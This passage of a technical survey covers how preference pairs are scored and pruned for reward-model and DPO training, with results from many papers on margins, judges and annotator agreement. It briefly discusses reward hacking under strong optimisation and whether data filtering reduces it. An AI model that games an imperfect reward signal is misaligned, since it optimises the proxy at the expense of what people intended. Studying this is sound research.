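This mostly favours pruning. Going from 300,000 pairs to 150,000 lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 3 per cent, so even a modest improvement in average label quality could offset the loss. The law predicts harm from losing pairs only when optimisation is strong enough for $K$ to exceed $\log M$, where the amount of data becomes the limit. Taken literally, the law also implies that a developer who halves the data should cut the divergence budget by $\ln 2$, about 0.7 nats, which in best-of-n selection means halving $n$.

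The law barely accounts for which pairs are removed, because Aouad and colleagues changed the size of the dataset by adding or leaving out whole prompts in an order unrelated to reward. A filter that removes every close pair, or nearly every pair in one language, reduces coverage unevenly, and the damage in that part of the data could be much greater than 3 per cent.

### Experiments that vary both

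The claim in step 4 is about pruning and optimisation strength together, but very few published experiments vary both at once. Coste and colleagues varied noise and optimisation strength without pruning. Gao, Alon and Metzler varied the filter threshold and $\beta$, but one at a time. Pan and colleagues compared reward models after reinforcement learning but did not track how the difference changed during training. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes data filtering as proven against reward hacking and cites several projects that filter pairs by reward gap, but a method can reduce reward hacking at one optimisation strength without helping more at higher ones.

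*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to treating pair quality and optimisation strength together. The paper found that the best value of $\beta$ depends on how informative the pairs are, so its method adjusts $\beta$ for each batch and also filters out outliers. If the best $\beta$ changes with the data, comparing pruned and full data at a single $\beta$ can favour whichever dataset that value suits better.

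The missing experiment would take fairly little compute with best-of-$n$ selection. It needs three reward models: one trained on all pairs, one on the pruned set and one on a random subset of the same size. One large pool of responses per prompt, scored once for gold reward, is then enough to compute the results at every $n$. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the pruned model's lead over the random-subset model should nearly triple between $n = 4$ and $n = 256$. If the lead grew much faster, that would suggest pruning had removed rare, large errors. If it shrank or reversed, that would suggest the pruned set had thin coverage.

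## Scoring pairs with reward models, judges and annotator agreement

Many developers choose which pairs to prune by ranking them by external margin and removing those with the smallest margins. A single scorer gives one number per pair, with no indication of how reliable it is. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* introduced a way to gauge that reliability by scoring every pair with ten reward models.

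### Mean and spread across several reward models

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train $M$ reward models on the full dataset, each with the pairs in a different random order.
2. Compute every pair's external margin under every model. Call it $d_{i,m}$ for pair $i$ and model $m$.
3. Take the mean and the spread (the standard deviation) of each pair's $M$ margins:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

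4. Rank the pairs by mean, and use the spread to work out why a mean is low.

The table shows four pairs with three models and invented scores.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Spread | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena question, correct label | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | Clear and correct |
| Cat's egg question, labels swapped | −2.4 | −1.9 | −2.6 | −2.3 | 0.3 | Wrong label |
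| "INFUSE into" against "INFUSE to" | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Near tie |
| Two long proofs, one with a hidden error | 2.5 | −2.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | Models disagree |

A cut at a mean of 0.5 would remove the last three pairs, but they need different treatment. All three models score strongly against the label on the cat's egg pair, so flipping it would probably produce a good example. The two "INFUSE" responses are about equally good, so dropping that pair loses little. The proof pair has the same mean as the "INFUSE" pair, but only because strong opposite scores cancel out. Its label may well be right, so a better scorer or a person should check it before anyone deletes the pair.

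The original experiment used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. A pair that favoured refusing a user's request for a singer's home address had a mean of 9.16 and a spread of 0.99. A pair of almost interchangeable replies to a request for a running routine had a mean of 0.0027 and a spread of 0.22. A pair about studying for a test, which the experimenters class as mislabelled, had a mean of −5.86 and a spread of 0.75.

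Across the dataset, the spread was lowest in the middle of the ranking and rose towards both ends, so a fixed limit on spread would remove some of the clearest pairs. Comparing the spread with the mean makes more sense. When the mean is 9.16 and the spread is 0.99, for example, it is clear which response the models score higher.

About a quarter of the pairs had a mean below zero. To check the ranking, the experimenters had GPT-4 label the validation set, sorted it by mean and divided it into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6 per cent of pairs in the top group, 54.4 per cent in the group near zero and 16.4 per cent in the bottom group. If GPT-4 were always right, flipping the bottom 500 labels would correct 418 of them and make 82 correct ones wrong.

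They also split the training data into tenths by mean and trained a new reward model on each:

- The lowest 20 per cent produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set.
- The next 20 per cent produced models with an accuracy of about 50 per cent.
- The remaining tenths all produced useful models, but the top tenth did not produce the best one.

Flipping the labels in the lowest 20 per cent made that data useful for training, but this is weaker evidence that the labels were wrong than it appears. A pair gets a strongly negative mean because its label conflicts with the pattern in the other pairs, so flipping the label is almost guaranteed to make the pair consistent with them. This would also happen if the label recorded a minority's sincere preference. GPT-4's disagreement with the labels in the bottom group is better evidence, because GPT-4 was not trained on those labels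 in the experiment.

The top tenth had a different problem. Training loss quickly fell to almost zero while validation loss rose, which the experimenters attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Soft labels helped. With $p$ as the reward model's probability for the chosen response, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha\log(1-p)$$

With an ordinary label, $\alpha = 0$ and the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at $p = 0.9$, a margin of about 2.2, and widening the margin further increases the loss even when the pair is easy to distinguish.

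The experimenters then trained reward models on the whole dataset, flipping or softening the suspect labels, and used these models for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The policy's divergence from its starting model rose steadily with the corrected reward models, but rose sharply and fluctuated late in training with the uncorrected one. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with corrected reward models clearly better on harmful prompts, and less clearly so on ordinary requests for help. This fits the idea that bad pairs matter more under strong optimisation, although the test used only 100 prompts of each type and repaired labels instead of deleting pairs.

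### Other scorers and their typical errors

Ten reward models require ten training runs. Most alternatives are cheaper, and some also bring in information from outside the dataset.

| Scorer | What it measures | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models trained on the dataset | How well a label fits the other labels | Several training runs | Approves any bias that most labels share |
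| Public reward models | Fit with other preference datasets | One pass per response and model | Carries over the tastes of those datasets |
| Language model as judge | A general model's rating of each response | One generated rating per response | Overrates plausible wrong answers |
| Several human annotators | How widely people share a preference | Several paid labels per pair | Too few votes to identify close pairs |
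| Margin relative to textual distance | Quality gap per unit of difference | A reward model plus the model to be tuned | Penalises improvements that need a full rewrite |

#### Votes of public reward models

Public reward models use different scales, so if their raw margins were averaged, the model with the largest margins would dominate the average. Voting avoids this by counting how many models score the chosen response above the rejected one. Yeh and Li include such votes in their benchmark of cleaning methods.

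Even a good reward model, used alone, flags many correct labels as wrong. Suppose 20 per cent of labels are wrong and a reward model identifies the better response 85 per cent of the time. It will correctly flag 17 per cent of all pairs and wrongly flag 12 per cent, so only 59 per cent of the flagged labels are wrong. If five such models have independent errors, that share rises to 90 per cent for labels that a majority flags. If they all make the same errors, it stays at 59 per cent.

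Reward models often disagree with the labels in preference datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* scored five public datasets with FsfairX, a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In four of them, FsfairX agreed with only 70 to 80 per cent of the labels. It disagreed less often on code pairs, possibly because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

Removing the disputed pairs still helped. A Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks rose from 51.4 to 52.9 with UltraFeedback and from 54.0 to 54.9 with TuluDPO, a larger general-purpose dataset. A Qwen model also improved with all five datasets. So a filter can be worthwhile even if many of the pairs it removes are sound.

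#### A language model as judge

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a specialised reward model with a judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and the judge scored 84.0. But DPO training on preference pairs built from the judge's ratings gave results 1.4 points higher on average than training on pairs built from the reward model's. A scorer's accuracy on a standard test is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful its scores will be.

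The simplest instructions to the judge worked best. Rating one response at a time from 0 to 9 led to an average of 43.5 across five benchmarks, compared with 41.5 when the judge saw both responses together. Adding detailed guidelines and required explanations to the paired format lowered the average to 40.3. A single deterministic rating beat the average of five sampled ratings by 1.9 points. He and colleagues suggest that sampling adds noise, but averaging normally reduces noise, so this result needs a better explanation.

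Judges can also miss plain factual errors. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an UltraFeedback prompt that asks for only the name of the singer of "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard*. The dataset's judge gave 2.75 to a response containing only the correct name, LaVern Baker, and 3.25 to one that named Cher and then went on to an unrelated question.

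Lee and colleagues caught this with a reference-based score, which measures how close each response is in meaning to an answer from GPT-4o. The correct response scored 1.0 and the others at most 0.22. This kind of score suits questions with one right answer but probably works less well for creative requests, where a good response may differ greatly from the reference.

Automated scores are also far cheaper than human labels. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.67 per human preference label and estimate that their own method costs about $0.005 per example. At those rates, 60,000 examples would cost roughly $40,000 with human labels and $300 with their method.

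#### Agreement and stated strength among annotators

Some datasets record how firmly people held their preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested three such signals on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. The signals were agreement among the four annotators, whether each called the preference "clear" or "slight", and how quickly they answered, since in principle people decide faster when one option is much better.

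Their method keeps all the pairs and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences. Suppose the first of two comparisons shows the stronger preference, and the reward model's score gaps for them are $s_1$ and $s_2$. Training maximises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The second factor is the usual Bradley-Terry probability for the weaker preference. The first factor is largest when $s_1$ is well above both $s_2$ and zero. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to ordinary reward-model training. When the method uses response times, it only ranks comparisons made by the same annotator against each other, because some people work faster than others.

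Over 30 random splits of the data, agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. It matched ordinary training with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.414$).

Response time was not a useful signal in MultiPref. Annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences, fill in categories and justify their choices, and Kaufmann and colleagues think this extra work may have hidden any link between speed and preference. In their simulations, where response times reflected strength of preference, the method needed 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match ordinary training. Response time might therefore work in a dataset where annotators only click on the better answer, but this needs checking before anyone prunes by it.

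Four votes are still a rough measure of agreement. If people are evenly split on a pair, all four annotators will agree by chance one time in eight. Four votes also cost $2.68 per pair at $0.67 a label, so it may make sense to buy extra votes only for pairs that a cheaper scorer has flagged.

#### Margin relative to textual distance

Two responses can differ in quality and in many irrelevant ways at once. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore divide the margin by how different the responses are:

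$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the external margin, and $e_\Delta$ is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one response into the other. $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the starting model gives the two responses.

For a margin of 1, the numerator is 0.231. If the responses differ by two tokens and 5 units of log-probability, the score is $0.231/8 = 0.029$, and whatever makes the chosen response better must lie in those two tokens. If the responses are separate essays that differ by 400 tokens and 30 units, the score is $0.231/431 = 0.0005$, about 54 times lower.

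Huang and Goyal trained small chat models on datasets with different average DCRM scores. A dataset's average DCRM correlated with the trained model's improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the margin alone. They then used DCRM to choose the best pair from five responses to each prompt. After correction for length, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model won 24.8 per cent of comparisons, up from 22.8 per cent when they chose the pair with the widest margin. The win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model barely changed.

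The margin is the most important part of this formula. When Huang and Goyal left it out and chose pairs only for the similarity of their responses, the larger model's win rate fell from 22.4 to 14.8 per cent. Leaving out the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0 per cent but lowered the result on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. These results fit Shen and colleagues' finding that similarity alone is a poor guide to a pair's value.

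Huang and Goyal also tried labelling pairs by reputation, always choosing the response from the stronger of two models. The smaller Llama model's win rate fell to 10.3 per cent, below the 14.2 per cent it had before any training. The stronger model's responses had a consistent style, including more emojis, which the Llama model picked up.

A similar collapse occurred even with score-based labels in experiments by He and colleagues. When every chosen response came from an outside model and every rejected one from the model being trained, the trained model averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, against 29.4 with a balanced mixture. Each of those pairs could have passed a margin filter, so a developer should also check whether the source of a response predicts its label across the dataset.

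### Why a margin alone is not enough

A pair scored 9 and 7 has the same margin as a pair scored 3 and 1. To test whether the chosen response's score matters apart from the margin, He and colleagues grouped pairs by that score and kept the mix of margins the same in each group. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than training on pairs where it scored 6 or less. On Arena-Hard, the difference was 17.1 points.

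Few developers have to choose between only good and only poor responses. A more realistic estimate comes from the experiment in which He and colleagues added their rules one at a time, using 14,000 pairs each time. After they had improved the scoring and selected pairs with moderate margins, requiring high scores raised the average from 42.6 to 44.0. All the rules together raised it from 40.4 to 45.7.

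The Alignment Data Map from Lee and colleagues plots each prompt by the average score of its responses and the variance of those scores, which serves as the margin when there are more than two responses. From the UltraFeedback prompts with low variance, they trained a Llama model on either the half with the highest average scores or a random half. They used both DPO and SimPO, a related method that has no reference model.

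| Training method | AlpacaEval win rate, high-scoring half | AlpacaEval win rate, random half |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 25.2% | 8.6% |
| DPO | 17.7% | 13.7% |

Neither criterion alone produced the SimPO result. Choosing a third of the data only by high scores gave 4.8 per cent, and choosing it only by low variance gave 6.3 per cent. The high-scoring, low-variance group also did best with all three scorers that Lee and colleagues tried, although its AlpacaEval result ranged from 16.3 per cent with a judge to 27.6 per cent with a reward model.

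The evidence is mixed for DPO. The random half did slightly better on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, and on AlpacaEval with a second dataset. Lee and colleagues repeated some runs with three random seeds. They label these repeats as SimPO, but the values closely match their DPO results, so the large SimPO effect may rest on single runs. In the repeats, the third selected by quality won 16.8 per cent on AlpacaEval, which was better than a random third (13.2 per cent) but worse than the full dataset (18.0 per cent).

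A margin also says nothing about the prompt. If a request is contradictory or leaves out essential information, a scorer may still find one response much better than the other. *When Data is the Algorithm* combined prompt quality with reward scores to build UltraMix from the five public datasets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the prompts. The first version kept a pair only if it passed these tests:

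- The prompt was good or excellent, and not very easy.
- FsfairX preferred the chosen response to the rejected one.
- The chosen response's reward was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for the code dataset.

Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. A Llama model trained on them averaged 54.2, barely above the 54.0 it reached with TuluDPO, the best single dataset. Its coding and instruction-following results got worse. The filter had cut the share of information-seeking prompts from 48.6 per cent in TuluDPO to 28.5 per cent, and the share of reasoning prompts from 19.0 to 5.8 per cent.

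The curators then put back 17,000 maths and code pairs, and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts were only average. The final UltraMix was 30 per cent smaller than TuluDPO and scored 56.0 with the Llama model. With a Qwen model it scored 62.1, against 59.6 for TuluDPO. It also beat TuluDPO on six other models.

With the Llama model, a version with only the reward filter scored 51.7, one with only the prompt-quality filter scored 53.3, and one with every filter except the reward filter scored 52.9. All three scored below TuluDPO.

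But simply removing the disputed pairs from TuluDPO had given 54.9, more than the first version of UltraMix. Much of the final gain therefore seems to come from restoring a good mix of tasks, which no pair-level score can measure. He and colleagues also found that choosing prompts on which several models' responses received similar scores worked better than choosing prompts that language models had rated highly, by 2.2 points on average.

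### When the scorer shares the data's mistakes

A reward model can memorise the label of a pair it was trained on. If that label is wrong, the pair still gets a positive margin and the filter keeps it. This was evidently not a severe problem on HH-RLHF, where a quarter of the pairs had negative mean margins even though all ten models had trained on each pair once. With further passes, accuracy on the training data kept rising while accuracy on new data stalled or fell, so longer training would make the scores less informative.

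Scoring each pair with models that have not seen it solves the memorisation problem. A developer could train ten reward models, each on a different random half of the data. Every pair would then have about five held-out scores, and the training would use as much compute as five full runs. Each model would be somewhat weaker because it would have less data.

Held-out scoring does nothing about biases that run through the whole dataset. If annotators favoured longer responses, all ten models will too, and the pairs this bias mislabelled will have a high mean and a low spread. The models differ only in the order of their data, so the spread between them measures how much that order matters and can't reveal an error they all learned.

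Public reward models are only a partial remedy because they are often trained on overlapping data. FsfairX, for example, was trained on a mixture of preference datasets. The UltraMix curators compared it with a second reward model and reached similar conclusions. This rules out a quirk of one model, but both could still share a bias. Yeh and Li also warn that automated cleaning can introduce biases.

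The final test can also be circular. He and colleagues used a language model to choose training pairs, and language models also grade several of their benchmarks. With all their rules in place, scores rose by 8.7 points on Arena-Hard and 6.8 on WildBench, which use such judges, but by 2.3 on LiveBench and 1.6 on the Eurus suite, where a program can check most answers. Some of the larger gains could reflect biases that the judges share, though preference training may also affect conversation more than problem-solving. This is less of a concern for the UltraMix results, which come mainly from tests with fixed answers.

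A developer could estimate what share of the pairs flagged by a filter have wrong labels by drawing 200 of them at random and having three new annotators label each one without seeing the original label. At $0.67 a label, this costs about $400 and gives an estimate accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The new annotators should come from a different pool or have different instructions, since otherwise they may repeat the bias that the check is meant to find.

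## Whether to keep the easy pairs or the hard ones

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the easy pairs or the hard ones. Several research groups train better models on easy pairs, which have wide margins, and argue that hard pairs are noisy or beyond the model's ability. Others keep the hard pairs, which have small margins, arguing that easy pairs cover what the model already knows. Both sides have supporting results on UltraFeedback.

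Some of the disagreement arises because "difficulty" can be measured in two ways. The two long proofs, for example, differ only by a hidden division by zero. An expert would score the valid proof far above the flawed one, so the external margin is wide and the pair looks easy. A small language model may not distinguish them, so its implicit margin is near zero and the pair looks hard.

### Dropping pairs the model cannot learn

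Gao and colleagues based their method, Selective DPO, on the finding that models learn preference pairs in a stable order. For 300 pairs kept out of training, they recorded the learned step, the first training step after which the implicit margin stays above 0.4. At that margin, the model gives the labelled preference a probability of about 60 per cent. The order was much the same across four models and ten training runs of each, even though the runs used different subsets of the data.

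Tracking every pair through every step is expensive, so the method uses a pair's DPO loss under models that have not trained on it. This loss correlated with the learned step at 0.92 to 0.93. The full procedure is:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train one model on each half by DPO.
2. Compute each pair's loss under the model that did not train on it.
3. Repeat with two more random splits. This makes six models and gives three losses per pair, which are averaged.
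4. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest average loss, starting with the easiest.

The six half-size runs take about as much computation as three full ones. On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of the pairs.

| Model and test | DPO on all pairs | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B, corrected for length | 15.1% | 27.1% |
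| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, corrected for length | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The headline gain of 9 to 16 points is in uncorrected win rates. The corrected gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points, because Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses.

Leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order of the easy ones, since shuffling the easy half worked about as well as sorting it. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing the hard pairs with easy ones throughout training made the hard pairs useful. Flipping labels also did little, both in the test on the hardest 40 per cent and when a reward model chose which UltraFeedback labels to flip. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity, which would explain why larger models did best with a larger share of the data.

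An experiment by Deng and colleagues complicates this explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on only the pairs with the most negative implicit margins, and its loss fell as fast as on the most positive pairs. The loss stayed high only for pairs with margins near zero. So a model can learn strongly negative pairs quickly, but it learns the wrong preferences from them. On UltraFeedback, training on 2,000 such pairs gave a win rate of 37.0 per cent, compared with 82.9 per cent for 2,000 random pairs.

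The hard half that Selective DPO removes probably contains both pairs the model can't learn and pairs it shouldn't learn. The test on the hardest 40 per cent used a curated dataset, which would contain few pairs that the model shouldn't learn.

### Why wide margins help with noisy labels

Deng and colleagues also offer a theory of why selecting wide margins works. Suppose two responses truly differ by a margin of 2, so people should prefer the better one 88 per cent of the time. If labelling errors add 2 to the margin in half of all cases and subtract 2 in the other half, the better response wins 98 per cent of the time in the first half and 50 per cent in the second, or 74 per cent overall. That corresponds to a margin of only 1.05, so a model that fits these labels learns about half the true margin. Deng and colleagues call this effect parameter shrinkage, and random label flips also cause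 it.

Selecting pairs by their observed margins has the opposite effect, parameter inflation. It keeps the cases where the error was +2, and a model trained only on those learns a margin of 4. The hope is that inflation offsets shrinkage, but it can go too far. If the model can separate all the selected pairs perfectly, making its parameters larger always lowers the loss, so training needs early stopping or some other restraint.

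Neither effect changes which response ranks first in this example, but a wider margin moves a DPO-trained model further from its starting point. Inflation therefore resembles stronger optimisation, and a developer might get part of the same benefit by training on the full dataset with a lower $\beta$. A comparison at a single $\beta$ can't separate the effect of inflation from the benefit of cleaner labels.

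Deng and colleagues' selection method, BeeS, combines two margins because either one may be wrong. A public reward model supplies the external margin. For the implicit margin, they train a small model by DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset and compare it with its untrained version. The method cuts off extreme margins and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. It treats the results as probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the label is right, and combines them as

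$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 0.5, so a low score from one source can sharply reduce the combined score of a pair that scores highly on the other. The formula is valid only if the two sources' errors are independent. If both are biased towards long responses, the result will be too high for pairs in which the longer response won.

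The next table gives win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways. TL;DR is a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Widest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Widest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| External margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
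| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Near ties did worse than random pairs on every dataset, whichever margin was used to identify them. Choosing pairs with wide margins of a single type didn't help on every dataset. Wide implicit margins did badly on TL;DR, and wide external margins gave no benefit on HH-RLHF. BeeS did well on all three datasets. The first two columns are based on 400 test prompts each, so differences of two or three points there mean little.

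An 8-billion-parameter Llama base model trained on 6,000 pairs selected by BeeS, a tenth of UltraFeedback, reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 19.5 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent when trained on the full dataset. Selecting pairs by the implicit margin alone gave 19.3 per cent, so the second margin added almost nothing in this case. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained 8.0 points over full-data training, and a Qwen model of the same size gained 6.5. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gained only 0.2, although its uncorrected win rate rose by 2.9.

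### High and consistent margins for reward models

For reward models, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the information that a single label leaves out. If 70 per cent of people would prefer response A, the ideal loss gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3. A dataset with one label per pair gives weights of 1 and 0 instead. Lin and colleagues calculate the mean squared difference between the two losses as

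$$\Big[\operatorname{Var}(p) + \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2\Big] \times \mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that people prefer the chosen response, and $d$ is the reward model's margin. The first factor shrinks when $p$ is high on average and varies little between pairs, an effect the paper is named after.

The formula is valid only if $p$ and $d^2$ are uncorrelated, but Lin and colleagues estimate $p$ from $d$. If $p = \sigma(d)$, the squared difference for a single pair is $\big(d/(1+e^d)\big)^2$. This is zero for an exact tie, highest at a margin of about 1.3, and close to zero again for very wide margins. The theory therefore supports keeping pairs with wide margins but gives no reason to drop exact ties, so the case for dropping them has to come from experiments.

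Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the absolute size of the model's margins, and trained new reward models on the top 40 to 100 per cent. They then used each reward model for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the tuned models' answers with the chosen responses in the test set. The table shows each method's best result across all the shares tried.

| Model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-margin subset |
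|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

The wide-margin subsets beat the best random ones by 6 to 9 points. With DPO, a similar filter raised the Llama 2 model's win rate from 66.8 to 73.6 per cent. When Lin and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the smallest margins, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50 per cent.

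Filtering for wide margins left the reward models' accuracy about the same but made their predicted probabilities more confident. Parameter inflation would have the same effect. With an unchanged KL penalty, wider reward gaps also push the language model further from its starting point, so some of the gain may come from stronger optimisation.

Using the absolute margin also has a drawback, because a pair with a margin of −5 ranks as high as one with a margin of 5. The filter therefore keeps labels that strongly contradict the reward model's scores. Given how harmful Deng and colleagues found the most negative pairs, a filter that took the sign into account might have done better.

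### The case for small implicit gaps

The main argument for hard pairs comes from *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025). Ties have a much larger gradient weight than pairs with wide positive margins. The model is also most uncertain about ties, so their labels should be the most informative. Qi and colleagues therefore rank pairs by implicit margin and keep the lowest tenth.

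The gradient argument has a weakness because it describes what would happen if the scoring model trained on the pairs, but Qi and colleagues train a different model. They compute the margins with a Llama model that has already been through preference tuning, together with its version from before that tuning. The model they train gives every pair the same weight at first.

The ranking also uses the signed margin, so selection starts with the most negative pairs. Yet Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable because the preference may be reversed, and their argument covers only margins of zero and above. On HH-RLHF, about a quarter of pairs had negative mean margins under the ten reward models described earlier. If the proportion is similar here, the lowest tenth contains no near ties, only pairs in which the scoring model rates the rejected response above the chosen one.

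Even so, the method beat random selection. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after DPO training.

| Dataset | Lowest tenth by implicit margin | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

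The gains over a random tenth are only about one point, but they appear on all four datasets. The comparison with all pairs is less informative, because on Skywork even the random tenth beat the full dataset. Scoring the Skywork pairs and training on the selected tenth took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for full training.

Reward models trained on the hard pairs also beat those trained on random pairs, by 1.3 to 4.0 points in average RewardBench score. They beat models trained on the full data for only one of the four datasets, SHP. With Skywork data, the hard pairs scored 77.9 per cent on the harder chat questions, compared with 64.3 per cent for random pairs and 68.9 per cent for the full dataset. But on reasoning questions they scored 61.4 per cent, slightly below the random tenth and far below the full dataset's 83.5 per cent.

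The results for different cut-offs suggest that the very hardest pairs are bad training data. Training on the lowest 5 per cent of SHP by margin gave a RewardBench score of 62.8 per cent, while training on the lowest 10 per cent gave 70.6. Too little data probably isn't the reason, because 5 per cent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a random sample of fewer than 8,000 Skywork pairs gave 71.9. More likely, wrong labels are concentrated among the lowest-margin pairs, and adding the next 5 per cent dilutes them. Training on a random 5 per cent of SHP would be a useful check.

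Qi and colleagues also tested Selective DPO, and it did no better than random selection on the length-corrected measure. But they kept only a tenth of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback and found that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, but Gao and colleagues use held-out loss.

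### What the model still has to learn

External and implicit margins can both be useful if they measure different things. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine them by subtraction. In the ideal solution to DPO's objective, the model's implicit margin equals the true difference in reward. The external margin therefore serves as the target, and the starting model's implicit margin shows how far it has already got. The score, called alignment potential, is

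$$\big|r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big| - \big|\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big|$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. A pair scores highly if the reward model sees a big difference between the responses and the language model sees almost none. The pair of proofs would do well with a good reward model, and the hyena pair would score low for a model that already knows the answer.

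DPO's usual implicit reward is zero before training, so Huang and colleagues use $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, as in SimPO. This $\beta$ sets the weight of the implicit margin relative to the external one and needs tuning. As it approaches zero, the score ranks pairs by external margin alone.

The absolute values protect against reward-model mistakes. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins would give 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so this mistake would have looked like one of the most valuable pairs. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of 1.3. However, the score can also be low for pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong and the reward model is right.

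Huang and colleagues used pairs that a Llama model and a Gemma model had generated from UltraFeedback prompts. They ranked the pairs by a score combining two margins, kept the top 40 per cent, and trained each model on its own pairs with SimPO. Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 2.5 points higher for the Llama model and 6.2 points higher for the Gemma model than with a random 40 per cent. Arena-Hard results were 4.7 and 7.1 points higher. Selecting pairs by the combined score also worked better than selecting by either margin alone.

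A developer can also reduce the influence of easy pairs without removing them. *DA-DPO* (2026) does this for models that handle both images and text by weighting each pair according to its difficulty. Rewards on the easiest pairs then grow more slowly during training than under ordinary DPO.

### Difficulty with a reliable scorer

Unreliable scores make it hard to tell why small-margin pairs do badly. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues remove this problem by assuming access to an oracle reward model, whose scores they treat as the truth. They define difficulty as the oracle's reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and vary it in reward-model training, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

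Easier pairs gave better results in all three cases, especially for smaller base models. The advantage remained when Wibisono and colleagues added noise to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20 per cent of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute.

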